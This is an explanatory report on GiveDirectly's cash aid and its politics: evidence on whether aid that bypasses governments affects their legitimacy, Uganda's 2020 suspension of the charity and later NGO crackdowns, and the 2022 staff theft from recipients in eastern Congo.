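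GiveDirectly also practises disclosure when its staff tell a Kenyan baraza (public meeting) that the charity is not part of any government agency. On this evidence, local politicians should get slightly less credit wherever people believe what the staff say.

Baldwin and Winters found a matching pattern in surveys from Malawi, Nigeria, Senegal and Uganda. People who lived near a recent aid project thought better of donors and NGOs only if they followed public affairs closely and lived far from the capital, where states tend to be weaker. This is a correlation, and distance from the capital is a crude measure of state capacity, but it suggests that the Ugandan result is not limited to Japanese grants.

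### Experiments in other countries

Evidence from other countries gives the fiscal contract theory little support. Dietrich and Matthew Winters told people in India about foreign funding and found no effect on their view of the government. *Do Anti-Poverty Programs Sway Voters?* (Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala 2017) reports that an earlier draft of the study suggested some loss of reputation for politicians, so any effect was probably weak. Dietrich and Winters later worked with Minhaj Mahmud in Bangladesh, where foreign aid improved people's perceptions of the state, according to Parks and colleagues.

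In another study in Bangladesh, Raymond Guiteras and Mushfiq Mobarak found that local politicians tried to associate themselves with an NGO's programme. Villagers gave the politicians partial credit while the politicians' role was unclear, but gave them none after learning how the NGO had allocated the benefits.

Blair and Roessler (2021), in *Foreign Aid and State Legitimacy*, expected American and Chinese aid to have different effects on how people see their states, because the two donors work by different rules. They combined surveys, survey experiments and behavioural games in Liberia with survey data from six African countries, paying particular attention to whether people pay taxes and think they should. They found little sign that aid from either donor lowered the legitimacy of African states, and if anything it raised it.

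This is the strongest evidence against the theory, since it covers several countries and measures the behaviour that the theory says aid will erode. But the authors compared one donor with another and did not separate aid sent through ministries from aid sent around them, so their result is compatible with the Ugandan finding that only aid that bypasses the government weakens support for it. USAID, which had an obvious interest in finding that aid does no harm, paid for a 2016 version of the Liberian study, *China and the African State*. It also helped to pay for Baldwin and Winters's work, which reached a less favourable conclusion.

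Parks and colleagues used repeated surveys of more than 5,000 Afghan villages between 2012 and 2014 to measure how often people got the kind of project they had asked for. Villages that got what they wanted gained confidence in their local and district governments, though the gains tapered off as aid became more responsive. The aid was not randomly assigned, so better-run villages may have been better at getting what they asked for. A randomised evaluation of similar village projects, which Parks and colleagues cite, found only small and short-lived effects on legitimacy, and the government these projects were meant to strengthen collapsed in 2021.

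### Hearing about aid and living with it

Everyone Baldwin and Winters interviewed lived near a project, and the groups differed only in what an interviewer had told them a few minutes earlier. Survey experiments like this can measure whether information changes who gets the credit, but not how the project itself affected people's dealings with the state, which is what the fiscal contract theory is about. Because most people assumed that the government was involved, a bypass project that nobody explains may well raise support for politicians.

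In *The Political Economy of NGO Service Provision*, Springman (2022) surveyed Ugandans some time after a trial had randomly given some communities health care from an NGO, alongside a similar government programme that covered everybody. People with access to the NGO's care came to prefer NGOs to the government as providers. Fiscal contract theory implies that this should have weakened their ties to the state, but they were no less engaged in politics and considered the government no less legitimate. They also gave more credit to the president.

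Springman's explanation is that Ugandans see NGOs as a resource that powerful people in government control, and reward whoever they think directed it to them. Ugandans have some reason to see NGOs this way. *Politicization of Non-state Cash Transfers* (2024), a comparison of Uganda and Tanzania, concludes that in both countries the state keeps control over cash schemes run by outsiders and uses them to maintain its relations with important constituencies.

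The results of this trial fit the rival prediction better than the fiscal contract theory, but they are still troubling. The outside health service did not weaken support for Uganda's government. It added to the credit of a president who had held power for more than thirty years, and may have made him a little harder to remove.

### When the government pays the cash

Few of these experiments concern cash, which differs from aid such as health care and wells. Most of the evidence on the politics of cash comes from schemes that governments run themselves. Those schemes also show the political support a state may forgo when outsiders pay people instead.

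Evans, Holtemeyer and Kosec (2018), in *Cash Transfers Increase Trust in Local Government*, studied a cash transfer pilot run by the Tanzania Social Action Fund, a government agency. The agency picked 80 villages in three districts and randomly chose 40 to start in January 2010. The others waited about two and a half years. Each of the 80 villages elected a committee by secret ballot. The committee surveyed the poorer half of households, the agency ranked them by factors such as roofing, livestock and meals per day, and the committee and village leaders approved the list. About 23 percent of households qualified. They received between $12 and $36 every two months if their children attended school and their young children and elderly members visited a clinic.

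After nearly three years, recipients trusted their leaders more than similar households in the waiting villages did. Trust rose mainly in elected leaders and hardly changed in officials appointed by the district. Recipients also thought their leaders more honest and responsive. These improvements were largest in villages that, before the scheme began, had held at least the four public meetings a year that the law requires. School and health committee records became easier to obtain, which suggests that local government itself may have improved a little, but financial records did not become easier to obtain.

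Recipients said they were more willing to help with community projects, but they did not take part more and were no more likely to vote. The survey also left out households that the committees had not chosen, which made up more than three-quarters of each village and had the most reason for resentment. The waiting villages knew that their turn was coming, which may have raised their trust too, or made them impatient. Even so, the basic result is plausible. People's opinions of the leaders who ran the scheme, and whom they could vote out, improved much more than their opinions of the appointees.

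A government programme in Uganda had a quite different effect. The Youth Opportunities Program, which the government funded with a cheap World Bank loan, invited groups of young people in the poor north to propose a trade to start, such as carpentry or tailoring. Officials found 535 eligible groups and let researchers choose 265 at random to receive grants. The grants averaged $382 a person, roughly a year's income. Blattman and colleagues had already shown that four years after the grants, recipients were working 17 percent more hours and earning 38 percent more.

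Most grant recipients credited the government, but they were no more likely to support it. In the 2011 presidential election, 88 percent of people in groups without a grant said they had voted for the president, and recipients were 4 percentage points less likely to say so. Recipients were also nearly twice as likely to have joined or worked for the opposition, though the rise was only 3 percentage points, from about 4 percent. In district council elections, recipients swung away from ruling-party incumbents by more than 21 percentage points.

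Blattman and colleagues think the money made recipients independent, because people with a trade don't rely on favours from politicians and so don't have to be seen backing the ruling party. Recipients' votes and public campaigning changed but their stated party preferences did not, as one would expect if the money had freed them to act on views they already held. Higher earners were also more likely to back the opposition. In Kenya, too, GiveDirectly's recipients had fewer private dealings with politicians.

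That explanation is attractive but unproven. The researchers had not planned to study politics, and they relied on people to report their own votes in a country where the ruling party suppresses its rivals. Recipients may have become more willing to admit voting for the opposition without being more likely to do so, although their party preferences did not change, which counts somewhat against this. In the version published in 2018, Blattman and colleagues describe the shift as slight and offer two other possible causes. Recipients may have credited someone else with the programme, or group members may have influenced one another's politics.

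The Ugandan result complicates the use of support for the government as a measure of harm. The ruling party lost some votes because of the programme, but if Blattman and colleagues are right, the programme made politicians more accountable. In fiscal contract theory, citizens hold rulers to account because they pay taxes, whereas these Ugandans may have done so because they no longer depended on politicians.

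### What a wider review found

*The Unintended Consequences of Social Transfer Programs* (Kosec and Mo, 2025) reviews nearly 90 quantitative studies, including some from 11 African countries. The most consistent finding, according to their 2026 summary, *Anti-poverty programs can change how people see the state and each other*, was higher support for politicians in office, especially where people found the scheme credible and well targeted. Some schemes had no effect or did damage, often where the government delivered badly or where people credited NGOs or donors. Giving people a way to complain and get an answer strengthened the benefits. Kosec also co-authored the Tanzanian study.

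On this reading, a scheme that bypasses the state denies it a chance to earn goodwill, and redress for people left off a list matters politically as well as to them. There are reasons to discount the headline finding, however. Kosec and Mo call the findings mixed in their review, and Blattman and colleagues note that earlier reviewers of the voting studies suspected journals of favouring positive results over null ones. Much of the evidence that transfers win votes also comes from middle-income democracies in Latin America, where governments can expect competitive elections and recipients can usually tell who is paying them.

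### Slow effects and lost staff

The longest of these experiments followed people for only a few years, whereas the fiscal contract, if it works as its proponents think, develops over decades of argument about taxes and services. The adults in these trials had dealt with a government all their lives before outside aid arrived. People who grow up expecting clinics from charities and cash from foreign donors might see their state differently, but no experiment has run long enough to test this.

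Opinion surveys also miss harm to the state's ability to do its job. *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda* (2020) studies a large foreign NGO that began providing basic health care in rural villages. The NGO hired away the government health worker in half of the villages it entered that already had one. In those villages, health care got worse and more infants died. Health improved where the NGO hired somebody else and the government worker stayed.

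Springman found that NGO health care left the government's legitimacy unchanged, but that does not rule out this kind of damage, because villagers may still think well of a state that has just lost its only local nurse. Cash schemes need fewer trained staff than clinics, so they should do less of this harm, but none of these experiments tested this.

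## Uganda in 2020, when a government stopped a programme its ministers had approved

In September 2020 Uganda's government suspended GiveDirectly, five weeks after the charity launched a pandemic relief scheme in the country's cities. Two ministers had signed an agreement for the scheme, and the finance ministry had said in writing that it had no objection. GiveDirectly had worked in Uganda since 2013 and knew its officials well.

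### From agreement to suspension

President Yoweri Museveni put Uganda under a partial lockdown on 18 March 2020. According to an LSE article (2020), he also warned that people who distributed food would be charged with attempted murder, because handouts drew crowds in which the virus could spread. Sending money to people's phones does not draw such crowds.

The Ugandan newspaper The Observer reconstructed the next months from letters and agreements. On 17 April GiveDirectly signed a memorandum with Betty Amongi, the minister for Kampala, and Raphael Magyezi, the minister of local government, with two more ministers signing as witnesses. Kampala's city authority agreed to appoint three technical representatives, advise on whom to cover, and help the charity get phone and ID numbers from phone companies and government agencies. This gave the state a say in choosing recipients, which it did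 not have in GiveDirectly's Kenyan villages. Foreign donors supplied the money, and the charity delivered it and ran the hotline.

On 7 July the finance ministry's top official, Keith Muhakanizi, wrote to USAID that his minister had no objection and the work could begin. The US Embassy later said that Uganda's Cabinet had vetted the scheme too. The scheme launched on 6 August, during celebrations of Lira's new status as a city.

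The National Bureau for NGOs, which licenses charities and came under the Ministry of Internal Affairs, had not signed the memorandum. It met GiveDirectly on 4 June, and on 22 June its acting head, Stephen Okello, asked for the charity's American incorporation papers, certificates of good conduct for its founders, its contracts with phone companies, the salaries of all its staff, and details of every beneficiary, including phone numbers. The finance ministry gave its approval two weeks after this request, and the launch went ahead anyway.

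The two sides met again on 28 August. On 9 September Okello suspended the charity indefinitely, and it stopped work two days later.

### How many people lost the money

Each person was to receive 100,000 shillings, about $25, a month for three months, and people facing eviction were to get double. Published counts of the people involved vary widely.

| What the figure counts | People | Who gave it |
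|---|---|---|
| Target for the whole scheme | About 190,000 | GiveDirectly |
| Target in six cities, paid for by the US | 120,000 | US Embassy |
| Target in Kampala, paid for by the UK | 55,000 | The Observer |
| Enrolled by September | 47,128 to 48,000 | US Embassy, GiveDirectly |
| Paid at least once | 19,000 to 22,000 | GiveDirectly |
| Already in a programme, or waiting to be enrolled | Over 100,000 | GiveDirectly |

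Some reports describe the 120,000 as families or households. The Independent, a Ugandan news magazine, put the American grant at about 36 billion shillings, the amount needed to give 120,000 people three payments each. Giving 190,000 people the same amount each would cost 57 billion shillings, or about $15 million, which matches press reports of the full budget.

The Observer also printed figures for each city as if they were enrolments. They add up to 138,000, or 193,000 with Kampala, so they must be targets. They exceed the American target for the same six cities by 18,000. Other funders may have covered the difference, since GiveDirectly said USAID was not the only funder.

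GiveDirectly said in September that about 22,000 people had received at least one payment, but in November it put the number at 19,000. The lower figure is probably right, because The Observer reported that 29,000 of the 48,000 people enrolled were still waiting for their first transfer. Tens of thousands more had given the charity their details but had not yet enrolled. The suspension also stopped payments to 18,000 people in GiveDirectly's other Ugandan programmes, including refugees and young girls.

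### The Bureau's reasons and the replies

Okello wrote that an investigation had found the cash likely to make Ugandans lazy and to encourage dependency, domestic violence and tension between neighbouring villages. He also questioned where the money came from. According to Jerving's *In Uganda, a government suspension results in a $10M loss for GiveDirectly* (2020), the Bureau also raised concerns about the charity's registration and approvals.

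GiveDirectly's country director, Michael Kayemba, told The Observer that he had not known of any investigation and that the Bureau had never asked the charity to answer its findings. GiveDirectly sent a formal response on 18 September. In public it cited research that cash does not usually make people work less. Francis Anguria, who chaired the council of a village where GiveDirectly had paid people earlier, said the grants there were too small to build even a simple house, so the people who built one must have worked to earn the rest.

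The Bureau's weakest objection is its doubt about the source of the money, because the finance ministry had been writing to USAID about the scheme in July. The worry about quarrels is more reasonable, since GiveDirectly sometimes delayed payments in Kenya until a couple had settled a dispute, and a scheme that pays one village and not the next can cause resentment. But Okello only called these harms likely, and The Observer's account of his letter mentions no actual cases.

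The objection about laziness is hard to reconcile with the government's own cash payments. In October 2020, while GiveDirectly was still suspended, the government and the UN's World Food Programme launched cash payments for 56,000 people, including refugees. In 2021 the state paid its own lockdown relief of about 100,000 shillings a person, the same sum as one of GiveDirectly's payments. A column in the Daily Monitor's *Covid-19* (2021) called this relief the personal idea of the new prime minister, Robinah Nabbanja. About 500,000 people qualified, though the vice-chairman of one taxi stage told Global Press Journal that only six of its 100 drivers had received anything.

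On 30 October USAID ended its $10 million grant, saying that the indefinite suspension contractually obliged it to do so. It said that GiveDirectly had answered the Bureau's questions and that "no irregularities" had come to light. But USAID was the scheme's main funder and had a strong interest in defending it, and it did not say who had checked for irregularities. It blamed "some elements within the government" for the outcome. The Observer reported that Britain withdrew too.

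### Why the Bureau may have acted

Ugandans were due to vote in January 2021, and many suspected that the election explained the suspension. *Govt links Shs 57bn COVID relief cash project to Bobi Wine* (ugdailyeye, 2020), a blog's copy of an Observer report, cites unnamed sources who say that Museveni ordered the suspension himself. Intelligence reports had supposedly claimed that the scheme was a way to bring in money for Robert Kyagulanyi, the opposition candidate known as Bobi Wine. Kayemba replied that any such reports were false. The evidence for this account is weak because it relies on anonymous descriptions of secret reports.

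The government's treatment of other organisations that season makes the story more believable. In October the Bureau halted a new coalition of election observers. In December the authorities froze the accounts of the Uganda Women's Network and of Chapter Four, a legal aid and human rights group. On 2 January 2021 Museveni suspended the Democratic Governance Facility, a large fund through which European donors paid Ugandan civil society groups, because he believed it was financing efforts to subvert the government. He may also have disliked money he did not control because a government grant scheme for young people had appeared to lose him votes in 2011. But the election does not explain why the suspension lasted for months after he won.

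Another possibility is that parts of the state disagreed. The Bureau answered to a different ministry from those that approved the scheme. Mary Karooro Okurut, a minister who had witnessed the April agreement, called the suspension unfortunate, according to New Vision's *Why USA suspended $10m COVID-19 relief to Uganda*. She added that the money was never meant to pass through the state's pandemic fund, whose fundraising she led. Museveni's complaint about the Democratic Governance Facility also fits this explanation. The Independent reported that he wrote that the finance ministry had "irregularly and unilaterally" authorised that fund, so he evidently did not consider the ministry's approval sufficient.

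Rivalry cannot be the whole explanation. The Observer reported that Cabinet extended GiveDirectly's suspension by two months in late October. If so, the body that had vetted the scheme helped keep it closed.

The Bureau may also have had genuine doubts. It had been checking its register since 2019, and only 3,810 of the 14,207 organisations listed that year held valid permits. The authorities suspended more than 200 groups working with refugees in the same month that the Bureau stopped GiveDirectly. A regulator could reasonably want to examine a foreign charity that was about to send $15 million to people's phones a few months before an election. Joe Huston, then GiveDirectly's managing director, accepted that the government was "well within its rights" to investigate.

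But a regulator that doubted a charity's paperwork would not normally need to rule on whether cash makes people lazy, a policy question that ministers had already decided. The Bureau also stopped the payments without a hearing. Peter Magelah Gwayaka, a lawyer at Chapter Four, told Jerving that the law required a fair hearing before an organisation could lose its permit.

The election is the best explanation of the timing, and the Bureau's licensing powers gave the government an easy way to stop the programme. How much the president himself decided is still unknown.

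### What the signatures were worth

Four ministers approved the relief payments in the April agreement, but this did not protect GiveDirectly from the Bureau, an agency that none of them ran. The Bureau's permit covered the whole organisation, so when the Bureau acted, it also closed programmes that had nothing to do with the agreement.

In Uganda, what donors and charities often call the government's consent consisted of several permissions from different offices. Any office could withdraw its own permission, and the president could apparently override them all. A charity can reduce the risk of being stopped by getting the regulator's agreement before it launches, which GiveDirectly had not fully done. Some risk remains because no outside body can hold a sovereign state to an agreement of this kind.

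States have good reasons to keep the power to stop programmes they have approved. If approval were irrevocable, officials could not stop a charity whose staff turned out to be stealing, as some of GiveDirectly's did in Congo in 2022. Suspension is also one of the few penalties a state can impose quickly.

Stopping the programme mostly hurt the people enrolled in it, who had done nothing wrong and had not been asked whether they wanted it to stop. USAID could spend its money elsewhere. GiveDirectly had lawyers and access to ministers, and it kept its staff of about 80 on the payroll until their contracts ran out. The people it had enrolled got a text message and could still call a hotline, but the operators had no power to restart payments. Those who had received one payment of 100,000 shillings were still owed two more, and most of the others had received nothing.

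Local leaders had no formal part in the decision either. Walter Ocitti, a village council chairman in Gulu, said the government was "just jealous" and had provided no relief of its own when people needed it.

In November GiveDirectly said it would look for new money to pay the nearly 50,000 people it had enrolled. Its later list of programmes in Uganda includes pandemic grants to teachers and urban refugees but not the city scheme, so it is unclear whether the people enrolled in the city scheme ever received the rest of their money.

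### The way back

GiveDirectly regained permission by negotiating with the president. Its leaders met Museveni at State House in Entebbe in June 2021 and again in Kampala later that year. According to Nile Post's *Museveni pardons NGO GiveDirectly; to give shs106bn cash to Ugandans*, the prime minister attended the second meeting with a minister from Internal Affairs and with Amongi and Magyezi, who had signed the 2020 agreement. The headline's "pardons" implies wrongdoing, but the stated objection to GiveDirectly was that its cash might make people lazy.

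Museveni asked the charity to be open with the government about its work, protect recipients from fraud and safeguard donors' money. He told the prime minister to work out how to reopen its operations. Development Diaries' *Uganda* reported that the payments also had to fit the government's priorities and that the charity had to accept official oversight. GiveDirectly said it had $30 million available for Uganda.

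Payments resumed, and in 2022 the charity reached 32,000 people in Uganda, according to GiveDirectly's *2022 Year-End Update* (2023). Its choice of partners also changed. GiveDirectly lists foundations and a research firm as partners in its programmes for coffee farmers and for refugees in Kiryandongo, which both began in 2019. For every programme launched after its return, it lists a ministry or the prime minister's office. These programmes include $1,800 grants near Mount Elgon, where landslides are common, and $1,000 grants in the poor northern region of Karamoja. In 2023 the charity also paid 1,000 people to supplement the Parish Development Model, a government programme.

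The terms of GiveDirectly's return fit the earlier finding that Uganda's government keeps control over outsiders' cash schemes, although a ministry's name on a list does not mean that officials choose who gets paid. The terms improve accountability by giving the state more oversight, but they also give the ruling party more influence over a charity that used to advertise its independence.

Much of GiveDirectly's recent work is with refugees, and Uganda hosts nearly 1.8 million of them. In 2025 GiveDirectly began using British money to give $1,000 each to about 4,600 newly arrived households in Kiryandongo. A trial in the Nakivale settlement, due to run until 2027, gives the same sum to about 5,700 households and tests whether training and mentoring increase the money's effects.

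### Suspensions before the 2026 election

GiveDirectly's suspension was an early case in a longer series. Uganda's NGO Act of 2016 requires every organisation to hold a permit and bars work that harms the country's security or laws. A 2019 amendment made it a crime to operate on an expired permit. In 2024 Parliament dissolved the Bureau as a separate body and moved its work into the Ministry of Internal Affairs (Atiya, 2026, *Gov't lifts NGO ban, but tightens political leash*), though officials still use the old name.

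In August 2021 the Bureau suspended 54 organisations. Staff of some of them told Human Rights Watch (2021) that they had no chance to answer the allegations first. One of the 54 was Chapter Four, whose lawyer had warned that GiveDirectly's case could set a precedent. Chapter Four went to the High Court, which lifted its suspension in May 2022 and called it "irregular", according to Human Rights Watch (2022). Courts can therefore give an organisation redress, though in this case it took nine months.

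The Democratic Governance Facility returned in a way more like GiveDirectly did. Museveni lifted its suspension in June 2022 on condition that the government had a part in its decisions, as Nile Post's *Museveni lifts suspension on DGF* reported.

A few days before the election of 15 January 2026, the Bureau suspended at least ten more organisations and had their bank accounts frozen. Most of them worked on human rights, journalism or election monitoring, and Chapter Four was again among them. According to Human Rights Watch, the Bureau cited "intelligence information" but gave no details.

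GiveDirectly kept working, which counts against an opposition-minded reading that Uganda treats all outside money as a threat. In July, when members of parliament asked why the ten were still closed, Prime Minister Nabbanja said some had become partisan. She cited GiveDirectly as an organisation that had resumed work after engaging with the government, as Odyek (2026) reported in *PM Nabbanja explains closure of some NGOs*. The comparison is not very helpful to the others, because a charity with $30 million to give away has something to offer ministers, while a group that tracks campaign spending can satisfy them only by tracking it less closely.

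Parliament had meanwhile passed a law aimed at foreign influence in general. According to the memorandum to *The Protection of Sovereignty Bill, 2026* (Parliament of Uganda, 2026), foreign aid to civil society brings "parallel programs" that conflict with the government's own. The Act took effect on 22 May 2026. It requires anyone who acts for a foreigner in a broad range of political activities to register with the ministry and declare foreign funding above 400 million shillings (about $106,000) a year, according to *Uganda's Protection of Sovereignty Act, 2026* (2026), a guide by ICNL, which studies civil society law. Offenders face up to ten years in prison, half the maximum in the original bill, according to the law firm ALN (2026).

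The Act also requires an agency to get Cabinet approval before letting a foreign-backed body perform certain government functions. That rule would not have protected the 2020 scheme, which already had Cabinet approval, according to the embassy. Humanitarian aid and development grants are exempt, but the Act does not define them. A cash charity is probably safe as long as officials accept that its payments are relief and not politics, which was in dispute in 2020.

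On 10 November 2026 the new internal affairs minister, Ephraim Kamuntu, announced that the ten organisations could reopen. He said some of what they had done was minor and "we are a strong government; we can ignore them", according to *Govt lifts suspension on 10 NGOs* (Anyait, 2026). He gave the order to Stephen Okello, who had signed the letter against GiveDirectly six years earlier. *Civil society welcomes Govt decision to review banned NGOs* (Agaba, 2026) reports that Kamuntu then explained he was reviewing each case separately, not lifting all the restrictions. By then most of the organisations' staff had lost their jobs. The director of the African Centre for Media Excellence, which trains journalists, said he was still waiting for formal word from the Bureau.

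## Eastern Congo in 2022, when charity staff stole from recipients

Two years after Uganda suspended GiveDirectly, the charity's staff in eastern Congo stole money meant for about 1,900 poor families. This time GiveDirectly stopped the payments itself, then needed a Congolese prosecutor's help to trace the money.

### One exception and many accomplices

The theft took place in South Kivu, a province where armed groups have fought for decades over land and mines. GiveDirectly normally gives a recipient a SIM card, which she takes to an independent mobile-money agent who registers it in her name. In South Kivu, reaching the nearest agent often meant a long and possibly dangerous journey, so the charity let its own enrolment team register the cards. According to GiveDirectly's public account, *Fraud in D.R.C* (2023), some of the team kept the registered cards and put different ones in recipients'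 phones.

The first payments went out in late August 2022. Staff, former staff and mobile-money agents took the money from the cards, and they did the same with each later payment until GiveDirectly halted the scheme in January 2023.

The exception made the theft possible, but GiveDirectly's other checks should have exposed it within weeks. As in Kenya, separate teams in Congo enrolled people, audited the work and took complaints. Paul Niehaus, the charity's co-founder, compared this to a separation of powers in an October 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. But the main conspirators held senior posts and recruited accomplices in every department of the country office, including audit. These accomplices suppressed complaints from families who had received nothing.

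Niehaus said the charity had weighed the risk of theft against the danger of travel and had got it wrong. Some villagers might have preferred to travel if they had known the risk of theft, but GiveDirectly made the decision for them.

### How much the thieves took

GiveDirectly published its first estimate in June 2023 and revised it that November, after completing its investigation.

| | June 2023 | November 2023 |
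|---|---|---|
| Amount stolen in Congo | About $900,000 | Just under $1.2 million |
| Families affected | Over 1,700 | 1,900 |
| Money delivered worldwide in 2022 | $147 million | $144 million |
| Published loss rate | 1.1 percent | 0.8 percent |
| What the rate covers | All known fraud worldwide | Congo only |

The loss rate fell although the sum had risen, because the June rate covered all losses and the later one covered only the Congo case. The June rate implies total losses of about $1.6 million, including some $700,000 from cases other than the main theft. If all those other losses still stand, the total for 2022 was about 1.3 percent. It may be a little lower, because the revised Congo figure includes other staff misconduct and may already count some of them. GiveDirectly also wrote in its June statement that its annual losses were consistently at or under 1 percent even with this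 case, which does not quite match the June rate.

The theft also hit South Kivu much harder than the worldwide rate suggests. Beasley (2023), in *GiveDirectly reveals DRC staff stole $900k in mobile cash fraud scheme*, reported that the charity had planned to spend $7 million there over two years, so even the first estimate of the loss came to 13 percent of the budget. The thieves took the payments of more than a third of the 5,191 families in the programme.

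GiveDirectly normally reports much smaller losses. In *$241,633 was lost to fraud this year* (2021), it estimated that theft, bribes and impostors had cost it 0.23 percent of the $106.3 million it had delivered that year. About 80 of its 750 staff worked on auditing and on protecting recipients. Niehaus told 80,000 Hours that he was happy with a loss of roughly that size, because staff who are told to aim for zero stop finding and reporting theft. He said payment companies he had worked in normally lost about 1 percent to card fraud.

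He is right about the incentive, but it makes a low figure hard to interpret, since the figure could reflect either little theft or poor detection. GiveDirectly published its 2021 estimate that December. A similar estimate in December 2022 would have left out the Congo theft, because nobody outside the conspiracy had noticed it yet.

For comparison, GiveDirectly quotes a former head of counter-fraud at the charity Oxfam GB, who said estimates of fraud losses run from 2 to 5 percent of an organisation's income. Those estimates include undetected fraud, while GiveDirectly can count only the fraud it finds or suspects, so the comparison makes GiveDirectly look better than it should.

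More checking doesn't always help. GiveDirectly used to compare its field teams' coordinates with satellite images to confirm that the chosen houses had thatched roofs. Niehaus said this worked well in pitches to donors but led to many audits that almost never found anything wrong, so the charity stopped doing it.

### Which checks failed and which worked

The families who had not been paid had the best evidence of the theft. Some complained, but staff involved in the scheme suppressed their complaints. The conspirators had also picked the most remote villages, expecting few people there to report missing money. GiveDirectly handled all complaints itself, so these families had no outside office that could take up their case against the charity's staff.

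Internal audit failed in South Kivu for the same reason. It worked in Ituri, another eastern province, where GiveDirectly was preparing a programme and had not yet paid anyone. In January 2023, newly hired auditors there reported signs of fraud, and the charity stopped the programme before it lost money. It then found similar signs in South Kivu and paused payments there too.

GiveDirectly cites this as proof that its audit system works. That is partly fair, since its own auditors found the fraud before any outsider did. But the discovery came from new staff in a different programme, and the auditors responsible for South Kivu had failed to catch the theft for about five months. If GiveDirectly had not been expanding into Ituri, the theft might have continued much longer.

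GiveDirectly needed the state's help to confirm its suspicion that money had gone to the wrong cards. With the support of the local prosecutor's office, it obtained the phone company's payment records, which confirmed that money had moved from the stolen cards to other accounts. GiveDirectly points out that cash handed over in person would have left no such trail. But a charity on bad terms with the authorities, as GiveDirectly was in Uganda in 2020, might not have had the help it needed to get the records.

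The Congolese authorities did less to punish the thieves or recover the money. GiveDirectly referred some staff and outsiders for prosecution, but it mentioned no convictions in its updates. By November 2023 it had recovered $11,500 through legal proceedings, about 1 percent of what it had lost, and did not expect much more. Most or all of the staff involved had left by June 2023. Niehaus said some staff left the Congo office simply because their contracts expired.

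After the theft, the accounting firm Grant Thornton reviewed GiveDirectly's fraud controls in Congo, and Humentum, which advises charities on finance, began reviewing GiveDirectly's controls worldwide. Because GiveDirectly hired both, they could recommend changes but not impose them.

GiveDirectly still stopped staff from registering SIM cards without extra controls, barred them from moving between the call centre and the field teams, and set up an outside whistleblowing line. It also gave community leaders and government authorities a direct way to raise problems with its senior managers in each country. This lets local officials help with complaints, one of the four functions, although the charity still decides what to do about them.

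It is less clear whether similar thefts had happened elsewhere. GiveDirectly had also let staff register cards in other programmes, but said it had checked them and found no signs of fraud. The New Humanitarian, a crisis news organisation, reported that the charity was auditing another of its African programmes. According to Africanews (2023), the Associated Press could not verify this, and GiveDirectly told the agency that full checks in every other country had found no other significant fraud.

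### What the families lost

Families who had expected the money told The New Humanitarian about debts and family break-ups. The debts are unsurprising, since a household that expects a monthly payment may borrow against it. Repaying families later could clear those debts but probably wouldn't reunite couples who had separated.

Recipients also waited a long time for their money. GiveDirectly halted payments in January 2023 and restarted them in February 2024, beginning with one pilot village. In each village it enrolled everyone again, and its auditors ran their own checks before any money went out. In September 2024 it expected all 5,191 families to be receiving money again by December, almost two years after the pause. It was also reimbursing the 1,900 families for the five months of payments that the thieves had taken.

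The other 3,300 or so families had lost nothing to the thieves, but they also went without payments for more than a year. The delay is defensible, because the investigation was still under way and a quicker restart might have exposed them to the same people, but the harm fell on recipients, as it did in Uganda.

GiveDirectly said it would have to use additional funds of its own for the repayments, since most of the stolen money was gone. Its donors therefore in effect funded the transfers to those families twice.

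### Whether cash is easier to steal

GiveDirectly says independent reviews have found cash no more prone to diversion than other aid. Several outside experts agreed when Context, a news site, asked them about the case. Chris Blattman, the economist who studied Uganda's youth grants, said that money sent privately to a phone could reasonably be called "the hardest thing to get shaken down for". Lynn Yoshikawa of the CALP Network, whose members work on cash aid, said that cash passes through fewer middlemen and leaves a clearer trail than food.

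That week, the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) and the United States suspended food aid to Ethiopia over widespread theft. The WFP's inspector general regularly audits its country offices, but the audits did not prevent the losses in Ethiopia. WFP (2023) describes one such audit, finished that May, of cash transfers in Congo.

Governments that hand out cash have similar trouble. Kenyan officials allegedly steered pandemic payments to friends and relatives, according to a Human Rights Watch report that Context cites.

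The claim about cash is probably right on average, and cash losses may even look worse than food losses because they are easier to count. But Blattman's argument assumes that the money reaches the recipient's own phone. In South Kivu it reached cards that the thieves held, so one dishonest registration also gave them every later payment, whereas thieves who rob food convoys have to rob another one to steal again.

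When fighting escalated in eastern Congo in early 2025, GiveDirectly tried a scheme without field staff, so that no field worker could swap recipients' SIM cards. It invited displaced people by text message and paid each person $300 by phone. According to GiveDirectly (2026), an evaluation by the American Institutes for Research found that 91 percent of recipients had recently been displaced and 53 percent got money within a day of signing up. However, people without a SIM card or account in their own name often waited weeks while the charity confirmed who they were, and some could not easily use the system. GiveDirectly's summary includes no figure for theft. Criminals can also take over a person's phone number after she has registered it, which ENACT (2025), a research programme on organised crime in Africa, describes as a major form of fraud in Congo.

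### Who could have forced the charity to disclose it

GiveDirectly published its account on 5 June 2023, about five months after it discovered the theft, explaining how the staff had done it and apologizing to recipients and donors. The charity had already shared the story with three news outlets, according to The NonProfit Times' *Officials Hope Transparency On Theft Will Blunt Criticism*. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the paper that charities more commonly disclose the bare minimum and get defensive. Niehaus said donors had rewarded GiveDirectly for its openness whenever something went wrong.

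That gives GiveDirectly a good reason to be open, and it deserves credit for the detail it disclosed. But it chose the timing, waiting until it could confidently explain how the staff had stolen the money. In 2024 it also delayed announcing the restart until all its operations were running, to protect recipients and staff from further fraud attempts. Both reasons are plausible, but people outside the charity couldn't check them.

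American tax law would eventually have required some disclosure. The Tax Adviser explains that charities must state on their annual return, Form 990, whether they became aware of a significant theft or other diversion of assets that year. The threshold is $250,000 or, for smaller organisations, 5 percent of receipts or assets. A charity that answers yes must describe the loss and its response, but should not name the culprits, according to Mondaq's *Washington Post Releases Database of Reported Nonprofit Asset Diversions*. GiveDirectly found the theft in January 2023, so it belonged in the return for that year. A board that wanted to hide the theft could have kept quiet until it filed that return and then written only a paragraph, or it could have falsely answered no and hoped that no member of staff contradicted it.

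GiveDirectly's audited *Financial Statements* (2023), which cover 2022, do not mention the theft, although the auditors signed them three months after the charity disclosed it. The stolen money was less than half a percent of that year's $261 million in spending, and auditors look for errors large enough to change a reader's judgement of the accounts as a whole.

Large donors have more power than individual donors. Governments and multilateral bodies gave GiveDirectly $72 million in 2022, and government agencies can audit their grants and ask for money back. Individuals gave $53 million, and in practice they can only stop giving. Many rely on charity monitors such as CharityWatch, which gives GiveDirectly a top rating. CharityWatch checks, among other things, whether the charity has a written whistleblower policy, but checks like this cannot detect a theft in a distant village.

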